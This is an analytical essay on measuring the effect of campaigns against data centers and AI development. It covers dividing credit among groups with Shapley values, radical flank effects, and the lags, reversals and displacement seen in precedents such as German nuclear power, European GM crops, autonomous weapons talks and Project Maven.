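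Campaigns also spill over into other places, as when a campaigner from Indiana helped the residents of Peculiar. If organizing in one county makes officials in the next more cautious, the comparison will understate the effect of the organizing. If a developer who meets resistance moves to a quieter county, that county will get proposals it otherwise wouldn't have. And if developers avoid well-organized counties, those counties will never enter the sample, so the study will miss what may be the movement's largest effect.

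How researchers find opposition can also create a false result. News reports are more likely to mention residents' objections when a project fails, so a search of news archives would find opposition mainly where it seemed to work. Council agendas and minutes, which GatherGov already searches, are less prone to this bias because clerks write them whatever the outcome.

A national group could measure an organizer's effect more reliably by holding a lottery. If 100 towns asked for an organizer and the group could afford 50, it could draw the names at random and then compare the towns that got an organizer with those that didn't. The comparison would show how much the organizer added to what residents were already doing, but not the effect of the residents' own efforts, because all 100 towns had people motivated enough to ask for help.

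## Dividing credit among several movements

In 2023, environmental, conservation and homeowner groups in Virginia founded the Data Center Reform Coalition to coordinate their opposition to new projects. In its first report, Data Center Watch counted 42 activist groups in the state and at least 142 across the country. When a Virginia county rejects a project, a researcher may be sure that opposition caused the decision but not know whose. Campaigners who want to slow AI may also welcome the decision for reasons that never came up at the hearing.

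### What data center opponents say they want

Opponents mostly give local reasons. In April 2026 Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. About half of the opponents mentioned heavy resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. In the University of Virginia survey, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future.

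People who speak at public meetings are more hostile to data centers than people who answer polls, because residents who don't mind a data center have little reason to speak. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reports that 90 percent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, and that water and power were the main worries.

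Researchers disagree about which local reason matters most. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) reports that Andy Masley reviewed the polling and concluded that utility bills and noise drive the backlash more than attitudes to AI do. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* adds that party affiliation made very little difference to people's views. But Data Center Watch found that activists' arguments differ, as those on the left tend to stress the environment and those on the right object to tax breaks.

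AI itself is part of these disputes. When University of Virginia researchers listed five factors, including AI development, close to 80 percent of both opponents and supporters said they had considered all five. That probably overstates how much AI matters, because it is easy to say one has considered something. But it suggests that an opponent who talks only about water may have other worries too.

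### When a local victory slows AI

In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center. The new board canceled the project a month later. Campaigns to slow AI were only just starting, so they deserve hardly any credit. Still, if the cancellation reduced the industry's computing power at all, it was a very small step towards those campaigns' aim.

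A campaign to slow AI should therefore keep one record of events that slowed development, whoever caused them, and another of events to which the campaign contributed. Campaigners can use the first to track how the world is changing and the second to judge their own work. If they mix the two in a fundraising letter, they will take credit for other movements' successes.

Motives also affect how long a victory is likely to last. Suppose residents oppose a campus because it would drain their wells and raise their bills. The developer could offer a cooling system that reuses its water and agree to pay for the new power lines. Many residents might then accept the campus, and their campaign would have achieved its goals. A group that wants less computing power would have gained only the delay from the negotiations. It is therefore useful to ask opponents what would make them drop their objection.

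AI safety groups still have good reasons to want such allies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial from March 2026 in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Stated willingness is a poor predictor of turnout, but the result is consistent with marches about extinction being smaller than the fights over data centers.

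### A moratorium with three groups behind it

Suppose residents, an environmental group and an AI safety group all ask a county for a moratorium, and the county adopts one. Suppose also that the county would have adopted it as long as at least one of the other two groups supported the residents. The residents might, for example, need an outside group to pay for a lawyer, which either group could do.

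The simplest way to assign credit is the *but-for test*, which considers each group separately and credits it if the outcome would have been different without it. The moratorium would have failed without the residents, so they get full credit. It would still have passed if either the environmental group or the safety group alone had stayed away, so neither gets any credit, even though it would have failed if both had.

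The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method in 1953, for dividing the gains when several players cooperate. To calculate a group's *Shapley value*, one imagines the groups joining the campaign one at a time and notes how much each adds when it joins. One then averages over every possible order. Three groups can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Group whose arrival makes the moratorium pass |
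|---|---|
| Residents, environmental, safety | Environmental |
| Residents, safety, environmental | Safety |
| Environmental, residents, safety | Residents |
| Environmental, safety, residents | Residents |
| Safety, residents, environmental | Residents |
| Safety, environmental, residents | Residents |

The residents make the difference in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. Each of the other groups makes the difference in one order and gets 1/6. The shares add up to one, interchangeable groups get equal shares, and a group that never makes a difference gets nothing. Only this formula has all these properties and also meets a technical condition about combining separate campaigns.

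#### The unknown rule

The calculation is easy because the example states which combinations of groups would have succeeded, but nobody knows that in a real county. Each row below gives the results for residents, the environmental group and the safety group, in that order.

| What the county required | Credit under the but-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
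| Residents and at least one other group | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Residents and the environmental group | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Any two groups | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three groups | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The safety group's Shapley value ranges from zero to a third, depending on the row. An evaluator could give each rule a probability and average the results. With a 50 percent chance of the second rule, 30 percent of the first and 20 percent of the third, the safety group's expected share is 1/12, or about 8 percent. This fraction depends entirely on the evaluator's guesses about how the county makes decisions, so it is less precise than it looks.

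The shares also depend on which groups are counted separately. If the environmental and safety groups merged, the outcome in the county would require both the residents and the merged group, so each would get half. The outside groups' combined share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing about the county had changed. With ten interchangeable outside groups instead of two, the residents' share would rise to 10/11. In a state like Virginia, where dozens of groups overlap and share members, the choice of how to count them could affect the shares more than any evidence about what the groups did.

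Groups also influence each other. If the safety group had trained the residents' leaders, some of the residents' 2/3 of the credit would belong to the safety group. The calculation also leaves out the county's commissioners, the local newspaper and rising electricity prices, though a movement's effect usually also depends on allies and public opinion. Including them would leave less credit for all three groups.

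A funder may not need a fair division of credit. In the original example, if the environmental group is certain to take part, paying the safety group to join adds nothing to the chance of a moratorium. If the environmental group has only a 50 percent chance of taking part, adding the safety group raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent. The safety group's Shapley value is 1/6 in both cases. A funder deciding where to send the next grant should ask what the money would add, given what other groups are likely to do.

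### When a militant group helps or hurts moderates

So far each group has either helped the campaign or made no difference, but a militant group might also change how people see the others. A *radical flank* is a group with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest of its movement. It may make the moderates look reasonable by comparison (a positive radical flank effect) or discredit the whole movement (a negative radical flank effect).

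Historical cases are hard to interpret because a group may turn militant when it sees moderates winning all the attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, therefore ran two online experiments with American participants. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical demands and whether it used moderate or radical tactics.

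In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups. Those who read about radical tactics, including blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, supported the moderate group slightly more than those who read about peaceful marches (5.25 versus 5.01 on a seven-point scale). In the second, 1,656 people read about climate groups. When radical activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees, support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3 when the other group was peaceful. Willingness to act on the moderate group's behalf was 53.1, compared with 48.9.

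These effects are small. In both experiments, the gain in support for the moderates was about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Radical tactics also reduced support for the militant groups that used them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it used moderate ones. Radical demands, unlike radical tactics, made no clear difference to support for the moderates.

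Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favors a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. People who hear about a militant group in March and a moderate one in June may just remember that the movement is unpleasant. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics lowered support for the cause. Both results can hold, since a protest can make people like a cause less and still make them prefer its moderate advocates. But Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for the wider cause in their own experiments.

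#### Just Stop Oil

The best-known test outside the laboratory concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people shortly before and after the protests.

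Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, according to an earlier account of the study, Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*. The rise could have had other causes, such as the United Nations climate conference COP27, which opened the day before the blockade. The researchers therefore checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth, and they found a weak link.

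Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. On the survey's scales, average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, compared with an average rise in support of 0.06. Even that third may not be an effect of the blockade, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate conference. Asking about the two groups in the same survey may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

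The blockade didn't clearly help the climate cause. Support for climate policies rose between the surveys, but not among the people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil in particular. Social Change Lab, whose researchers led the study, attributes that rise mostly to COP27. The organization isn't neutral. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest. Social Change Lab did publish its analysis plan in advance and its data afterwards.

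*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt, reports preliminary results on attitudes to the environment from a study of British news coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and showed people a random selection of 100. Real articles are a better test than invented groups because they include hostile headlines.

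#### Evidence on AI protest

Nobody appears to have measured a radical flank effect for AI. Social Change Lab said in its funding bid on Manifund that there was virtually no empirical research even on the broader question of how to mobilize people around AI.

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He had posted on a public forum run by PauseAI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. Stop AI had taken direct action against OpenAI the year before. The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that radical outbursts can give moderates more credibility, and that the movement was gaining leverage. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI feared that such attacks would make a peaceful movement look bad (Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed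 a dark underbelly*).

McAdam knows the history of movements well, but neither man was reporting a measurement. The Just Stop Oil study was possible because the researchers knew the date of the blockade and could survey people beforehand. Nobody can do that for a secret attack, but researchers could still show some people a news report about the attack and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups about PauseAI.

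The experiments on other movements give some hints about AI groups. PauseAI and ControlAI both use lawful, peaceful tactics and differ mainly in what they ask for. If radical demands have little effect, PauseAI's call for a pause won't by itself make ControlAI's proposals look moderate. The quick condemnations in April were probably sensible, because *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect the moderate group's benefit to shrink, or even become a loss, if critics persuade the public that the two groups are one.

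A flank effect would further complicate the division of credit. Suppose a moderate group alone has a 40 percent chance of winning a law, a militant group alone has none, and the two together have a 50 percent chance. The Shapley value assigns 45 of those 50 percentage points to the moderates and 5 to the militants, even if the moderates condemn everything the militants do. If the two together had only a 30 percent chance, the militants' share would be minus 5 points.

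### Reasons to claim credit and reasons to hide it

Groups know best what they did, but they seldom have a reason to describe it neutrally. Donors prefer to support winners, volunteers want to know that their work mattered, and a reputation for winning helps a group get invited to future meetings. A group that is modest about its role is at a disadvantage if every other applicant for the same grant is claiming a victory.

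Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had achieved its demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that newspapers wrote more about oil and gas licences when they wrote more about the group, but only 17 of 250 people surveyed could state the group's demand fairly accurately. The paper concluded that it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign.

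The same campaign shows why a politician's denial is weak evidence that an unpopular group failed. Labour, then in opposition, promised to end new licences. A Conservative minister called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and Labour's leaders called the group "pathetic". Only 16 percent of the public had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil, so Labour would have had good reason to deny the group's influence whether or not it had any.

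Campaigners may have reasons to hide their part too. Lawmakers are more likely to champion a bill that looks like their own idea, so a lobbying group may let them take the credit. In a data center fight, a national group that advertises its role makes it easier for the developer to say outsiders stirred up the town. President Trump has already called the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts told PolitiFact was an exaggeration, according to a headline listed by Data Center Watch. An AI safety group that paid for a town's lawyer might do more good by keeping quiet about it.

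Public claims of credit favor groups that depend on publicity and miss those that depend on discretion. Asking each group to divide the credit only among the others would remove the most obvious bias, which is that groups inflate their own share. Confidential interviews would let discreet groups describe their role, provided the interviewer could check their accounts with someone else. Neither method would remove bias from rivalry or friendship between the people answering.

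### Judging the group instead of the victory

Funders might do better not to divide the credit for a single victory if nobody can do so reliably. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, made this case in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They argue that no successful campaign is the work of one organization, and that funders should evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy.

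Teles and Schmitt's main example compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Supporters of both spent years building coalitions, winning over businesses and paying for publicity. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". A funder who judged the campaigns by their results would have learned the wrong lesson about which tactics work.

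Tactics also lose their effect with overuse. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to show that an issue had mass support, but it became nearly useless once everyone did it. Interim goals can also mislead, because a small early law may alert the opposition or convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

Teles and Schmitt would instead look at a group's *strategic capacity*, its ability to notice that the political situation has changed and adapt to it. They would ask other people in the field which groups those people listen to and trust, and would credit a group for benefits that go to others. For instance, a group that keeps losing its trained staff to larger organizations may be succeeding. They also want funders to judge all their grants together over many years, and to accept many failures for the sake of a few notable successes.

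A funder assessing a safety group that works on data centers might ask whether residents call the group when they need help before a hearing, and what the group did after a council rejected its first argument. Someone outside the group can check both answers without estimating what share of a moratorium the group caused.

The obvious objection is that this approach makes failure hard to detect, as it is hard to detect in a movement that is always preparing for a rare opening. A group's supporters can describe any change of plan as adaptability. The approach also relies on the judgment of an evaluator who needs the trust of the people being evaluated and may come to like them. Teles and Schmitt say that events vindicated conservative foundations whose staff relied on their own judgment, but they don't compare those foundations with funders that used metrics.

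If a good advocacy group has a 10 percent chance of a notable success in a decade, about nine in ten good groups will have none, so one group's lack of success is weak evidence that the group is bad. A funder with 20 such groups would have only a 12 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so a decade without any would be a real warning. But that assumes the groups succeed or fail independently. Groups working on AI in one country face the same government and the same industry, so one hostile administration could defeat all of them, good and bad.

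In a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, professional evaluators agreed that advocacy is different but objected that their field has tools besides randomized trials. As in contribution analysis, they test a client's assumptions about how change will happen, which would make failure easier to see. A group might write down that it expects a governor to respond to rising electricity bills, and what it will do if the governor doesn't. If bills rise and the group carries on as before despite the governor's inaction, its funder will have evidence that the group adapts poorly, without waiting ten years for a law.

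## When to measure: delays, reversals and displaced activity

Data Center Watch's *Briefing 04/10/2026* (2026) reported that the supervisors of Imperial County, California, approved a huge data center in April 2026 despite strong local opposition. An evaluator who stopped measuring that month would have recorded a defeat for the residents, but in June the supervisors halted the $10 billion project with an emergency moratorium, which would have changed the result to a win. Freiberger's *Imperial County California Hits the Brakes* reports that the county has until 2027 to rewrite its data center rules with a 19-member committee, so the result could change again.

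Three problems make a verdict depend on when and where someone looks:

- *Lag*: an effect arrives long after the campaigning that helped to cause it, so an early evaluation misses it.
- *Reversal*: someone undoes a win, so an early evaluation overstates it.
- *Displacement*: an activity that stops in one place moves to another place or company, so an evaluation that looks only at the first place overstates the win.

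Most AI campaigns are too young to show how far a verdict can swing over decades. Campaigns against earlier technologies have longer records.

### German nuclear power

Germany's anti-nuclear movement grew in the 1970s. The Green party formed on an anti-nuclear platform and pushed the much larger Social Democrats to oppose nuclear power too.

| Date | What happened | Likely verdict at the time |
|---|---|---|
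| Mid-1990s | Reactors still supply much of Germany's electricity | Influence on parties, but not on policy |
| 2002 | A government of Social Democrats and Greens passes a law to phase out nuclear power slowly | Success after about 30 years |
| 2010 | Angela Merkel's government extends the reactors' lives, which promises their owners about €73 billion in extra profit | Reversal |
| 2011 | After the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament votes to close every reactor by the end of 2022 | Success again |
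| April 2023 | The last three reactors close, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Lasting success, at least inside Germany |

Under the 2002 law, the last reactors would probably have closed in about 2021 or 2022. Someone who compared only 2002 with 2023 would therefore hardly notice the 2010 reversal, which looked at the time like the end of the policy.

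The Fukushima accident is the strongest explanation for Germany's nuclear phase-out that leaves out the movement. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident and changed course within days of it. But France kept its reactors after the same accident. Germany differed in having mass protests, a Green party that threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and a recent phase-out plan it could return to. It also depended much less on nuclear power than France did, which made a phase-out easier. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protests raised the probability of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only a few hours of research.

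How far a movement has succeeded also depends on the area its goal covers. Germany still buys some electricity from neighbors that run reactors, including France. A movement that wanted Europeans to stop using nuclear power has therefore won only in part, even though one that wanted no reactors on German soil has won completely.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European activists began questioning the safety of genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1980s, when most people had never heard of such crops. An evaluator in 1995 would have seen few results from more than a decade of campaigning.

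Four years later, the same evaluator would have seen one of the fastest victories of any technology campaign. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which stopped EU approvals for several years.

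Approvals of GM crops in Europe resumed in 2004, so an evaluator who tracked only the moratorium would have recorded a reversal. But few European farmers planted the crops, even after the moratorium ended. In 2018, GM crops covered about 0.1 million hectares in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Mad cow disease is the best rival explanation. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Europeans therefore had good reason to distrust food regulators just as the first GM shipments arrived. GM food also offered shoppers almost no benefit, and people remained much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine. But mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, so somebody had to persuade the public to connect the two.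 Campaigners were doing that in the same months, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the scare. Harrison estimated it at 30 to 50 percentage points.

The movement kept GM crops out of European fields, but farmers elsewhere went on planting them, and Europe imports some of what they grow.

### Autonomous weapons

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Two days later the US Defense Department issued its first policy on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition then preparing its public launch. Officials can hardly have drafted a Pentagon directive in two days, so the timing is weak evidence that the call prompted the policy.

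| Date | What happened | Likely verdict at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The campaign launches in April, and governments agree to discuss the weapons at the United Nations (UN) | Very fast success in setting the agenda |
| 2017 | Governments hold only one of their planned meetings | Stalled |
| 2019 | Governments adopt 11 guiding principles | Some progress on content, none of it binding |
| December 2021 | A review conference ends without binding controls | Failure |
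| November 2023 | 164 states vote in a UN committee for the first resolution on the weapons | Broad support, but still no rules |
| November 21, 2026 | Governments agree to work on a possible accord by 2028 | Disputed |

Campaigners themselves were harsh about the low points. Stop Killer Robots called 2017 a lost year for diplomacy (*2017*), and a campaign spokesperson, Noel Sharkey, described the 2021 conference as "a complete failure" (Fortune, 2021). Yet that conference also gave governments a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which the UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists in its official chronology.

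The 2026 decision uses the same verb, with governments agreeing in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That headline emphasizes the lack of commitment, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasizes the progress towards a pact. The talks' Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, but a diplomat from a country that wanted binding law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). Compared with the 2021 mandate, the new one has a more definite product and a date, but it leaves open whether the rules will bind anyone.

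Both the progress and the delay have good explanations that don't involve the campaign. Armies have started using such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which would alarm diplomats even if no one had campaigned. As for the delay, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the talks need consensus among 128, and Russia, the United States and Israel were opposed. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the consensus rule and the lack of deadlines, and argued for negotiating elsewhere. A treaty among willing countries would probably come sooner. But if the main producers stayed out, they could keep building the weapons, and the treaty might have little effect on how many exist.

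The lag also makes these weapons harder to control. They were mostly hypothetical when the talks began in 2014, but a treaty in 2028 would have to restrain weapons that armies already own rather than prevent them.

### Project Maven

Google's employees won faster than any of these movements did. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance. An evaluator that summer would have recorded a clear win, including a written policy.

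Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware. The protest changed which company did the work, and perhaps when, but the Pentagon still got its system. The employees succeeded for a time if they wanted to keep their own labor out of drone warfare, but if they wanted to limit military AI, they did little more than displace the work.

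The pledge lasted about seven years. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance, citing global competition over AI (The Next Web). In April 2026 more than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse a deal for classified military work (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google signed the deal anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the deal from inside the company while senior managers insisted that it wouldn't give in. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

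Some written limits remain. The 2026 contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. Google also left a $100 million drone swarm program after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. The 2018 protest may have helped make such reviews normal at Google, but that would be hard to prove.

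Competition probably explains much of the employees' loss of influence. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, which allowed use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon excluded it. A company gains less by refusing work that it expects its rivals to take, even if its staff object to the work.

A customer can also use its contract to prevent a repeat of Maven. Israel's Project Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from shutting off their services or denying them to particular government bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Pi and colleagues think this made the employees' protests ineffective. Even if the protests had persuaded management, it could not have granted the employees' demand without breaking the contract.

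### Where refused data centers go

People in the industry often say that a refused data center just goes somewhere else. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026) says the capital "doesn't disappear, it relocates". Iceotope sells cooling equipment for data centers, and its article doesn't trace any refused project to a new site. S&P Global quotes a lawyer for developers who is also sure that the data centers will be built.

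Developers sometimes move a refused project elsewhere, as Amazon did from Tucson to the surrounding county. But a few cases can't show what share of refused projects move, and published cancellation counts generally don't record where developers go next.

Spending figures don't show the effect of opposition either. Iceotope reports that in May the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large American technology companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. Cancellations were rising at the time, so opposition hadn't made total spending fall, but spending might have been higher without it. Opposition could even raise spending if developers have to pay for quieter equipment or more distant land.

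The measured effect of blocking a data center depends on both the date and the area counted. Suppose a town refuses a 300 MW campus that would have opened in January 2028, and the developer opens a 240 MW campus in another state a year later. At the end of 2028, the country has 300 MW less than it would have had, but by the end of 2029 the gap is only 60 MW. The town has avoided all 300 MW on both dates, while the people near the new site have 240 MW they may not want. A campaign for community control could fairly call this a success for the town, but a campaign to slow AI should count a one-year delay of 240 MW and a permanent loss of 60 MW.

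To measure displacement properly, a researcher would list every refused project, find out what its developer built over the next three years, and compare that with what similar developers built without being refused. The comparison matters because developers often ask for land and power in several places at once, so they would have built on some of the later sites anyway.

### What the other side does in response

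A movement's opponents may organize in response, which sociologists call *countermobilization*. An evaluator who records only the movement's wins will overstate its effect.

The data center industry and its allies have fought back, according to Fortune (2026). Developers sued Saline Township in Michigan and Chatham County in North Carolina. Officials in Hood County, Texas, voted down a moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that preempts some local zoning of data centers, but New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. Technology companies and investors have put money into super PACs to elect friendly candidates.

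Older campaigns met the same resistance. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, and American biotech companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. After Germany's 2011 decision, the energy company Vattenfall sued for €4.7 billion.

Companies would have spent some of this money anyway, so only the part that the movement provoked should count when assessing its effects. Even a super PAC that formed before a campaign became prominent may have attracted later donations because of the campaign.

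Opponents' spending, like the number of briefings a campaign holds, is a poor measure of results. Monsanto's advertising didn't stop Europeans from turning against GM food. It is better to record what opponents won, in the same terms as the movement's gains. If ten towns adopt moratoria and the state responds by taking zoning powers away from two hundred, the movement's net effect on community control is negative. The state's response may come a year or two after the moratoria, because industry-backed candidates first have to win their elections.

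### Whether these precedents apply to AI

Harrison collected such cases to answer Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in a 2023 book that general-purpose technologies always spread in the end. Harrison replied that stopping a technology depends on who is driving it and why people want to restrain it, so these are a better basis for comparison than AI's usefulness. By that standard, the best precedents are nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, ozone-damaging chemicals, GM crops and experiments in cooling the planet. Powerful companies or military interests backed most of these, and protesters still won at least some restraint.

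Harrison also spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM crop case alone and surveyed six historians. The result was less encouraging for AI campaigners, because an American pause on AI looked unlikely in the short term. The main reason was that hardly any politicians supported one, whereas Europe's anti-GM movement had Green parties in government.

Harrison posted both studies on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers raised objections. One reader argued that AI is more like the railroads than GM crops, because companies could spend tens of billions of dollars defending it and governments see it as vital to national competitiveness. Harrison answered that the earlier industries also had a great deal to lose, and that biotech companies had probably lobbied harder in the 1990s than AI companies were lobbying in 2023.

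That answer is less convincing now that six companies plan to invest more than $750 billion in a year. But Harrison's main reason for pessimism has also weakened. By September 2026, a British MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and a US senator was working on legislation for a pause. Anyone using an argument from history should therefore give the date of the argument as well as the dates of the events it cites.

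Another reader pointed out that people restrained most of these technologies only after using them, and that waiting for harm could be fatal with very advanced AI. Harrison agreed that restraint would have to come before deployment. The closest precedent is a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight, which the university's advisers put on hold in 2021, about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, objected. But a university experiment with no customers is much easier to stop than a company with billions already invested.

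Harrison originally calculated a protest's influence by subtracting the chance of success without protest from 100 percent, but corrected the definition after a reader objected that it treats success as certain once people protest. If protest raises the chance of a law passing from 40 to 60 percent, its effect is 20 percentage points, but the original formula gives 60.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the formula. Harrison looked for technologies that had been restrained, where protest might have helped. These cases disprove the claim that no one can ever refuse a profitable technology, but they can't show how often protesters succeed. One reader also suspected a bias in the other direction, because a technology that protesters stopped early may look in hindsight as if it would never have worked.

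AI campaigners also disagree about which precedent to follow. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes activists who want to borrow from the climate movement and build broad public appeal, and others who doubt that this suits a field used to working behind the scenes.

### Measures for a campaign that can't wait

Germany's last reactors closed 21 years after the first exit law, and the autonomous weapons campaign took 13 years to get a deadline. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years that the Geneva diplomats have given themselves. A campaign to restrain AI could therefore succeed at the usual speed and still be too late to serve its purpose.

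Pi and colleagues describe four shorter disputes that each ended in the year they began, including the one over England's exam grades. All four concerned immediate harms that the institution could easily fix. Campaigns against future harms seldom have that advantage, so an evaluator needs something to measure while waiting for an outcome.

How hard a win would be to undo is a defensible measure, and an evaluator can judge it on the day of the win. Google could delete its Maven weapons pledge without anyone else's approval. Merkel needed a parliamentary majority to weaken Germany's 2002 nuclear exit law, and restarting a reactor is expensive once workers have begun to dismantle it. An evaluator who recorded who could reverse each win, and what they would need to do so, would have seen in 2018 that Google's pledge was fragile.

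Another measure is the share of wins that survive for a year. The calculation must leave out wins that are less than a year old. Suppose a tracker lists 100 wins, of which 40 are at least a year old, and opponents undid 10 of those 40 within their first year. The one-year survival rate is 75 percent, because 30 of the 40 survived. If nobody has yet undone any of the other 60, dividing by all 100 gives 90 percent. Most wins in a fast-growing movement are recent, so this mistake will nearly always overstate the survival rate.

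Evaluators should also check whether institutions carry out their promises, because Pi and colleagues found that institutions often delay or narrow them. Amazon, for example, continued a disputed practice while appealing the fines. A system that one agency abandons may also reappear at another.

Pi and colleagues suggest that when a harm hasn't happened yet, campaigners may achieve more by first gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards. For frontier AI, an evaluator could ask whether a government has the legal power to stop a dangerous model, whether its inspectors can see unreleased models, and how many days the government would need to act. These measures are useful because they show whether restraint is still possible, even if no one has exercised it.

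Safeguards also carry a risk, because an industry may accept them to avoid limits. The autonomous weapons talks produced principles, mandates and meetings for over a decade while the weapons went from design to use in combat. A campaign can guard against this by setting a date in advance after which it will count a safeguard as progress only if someone has used it to stop or change something.
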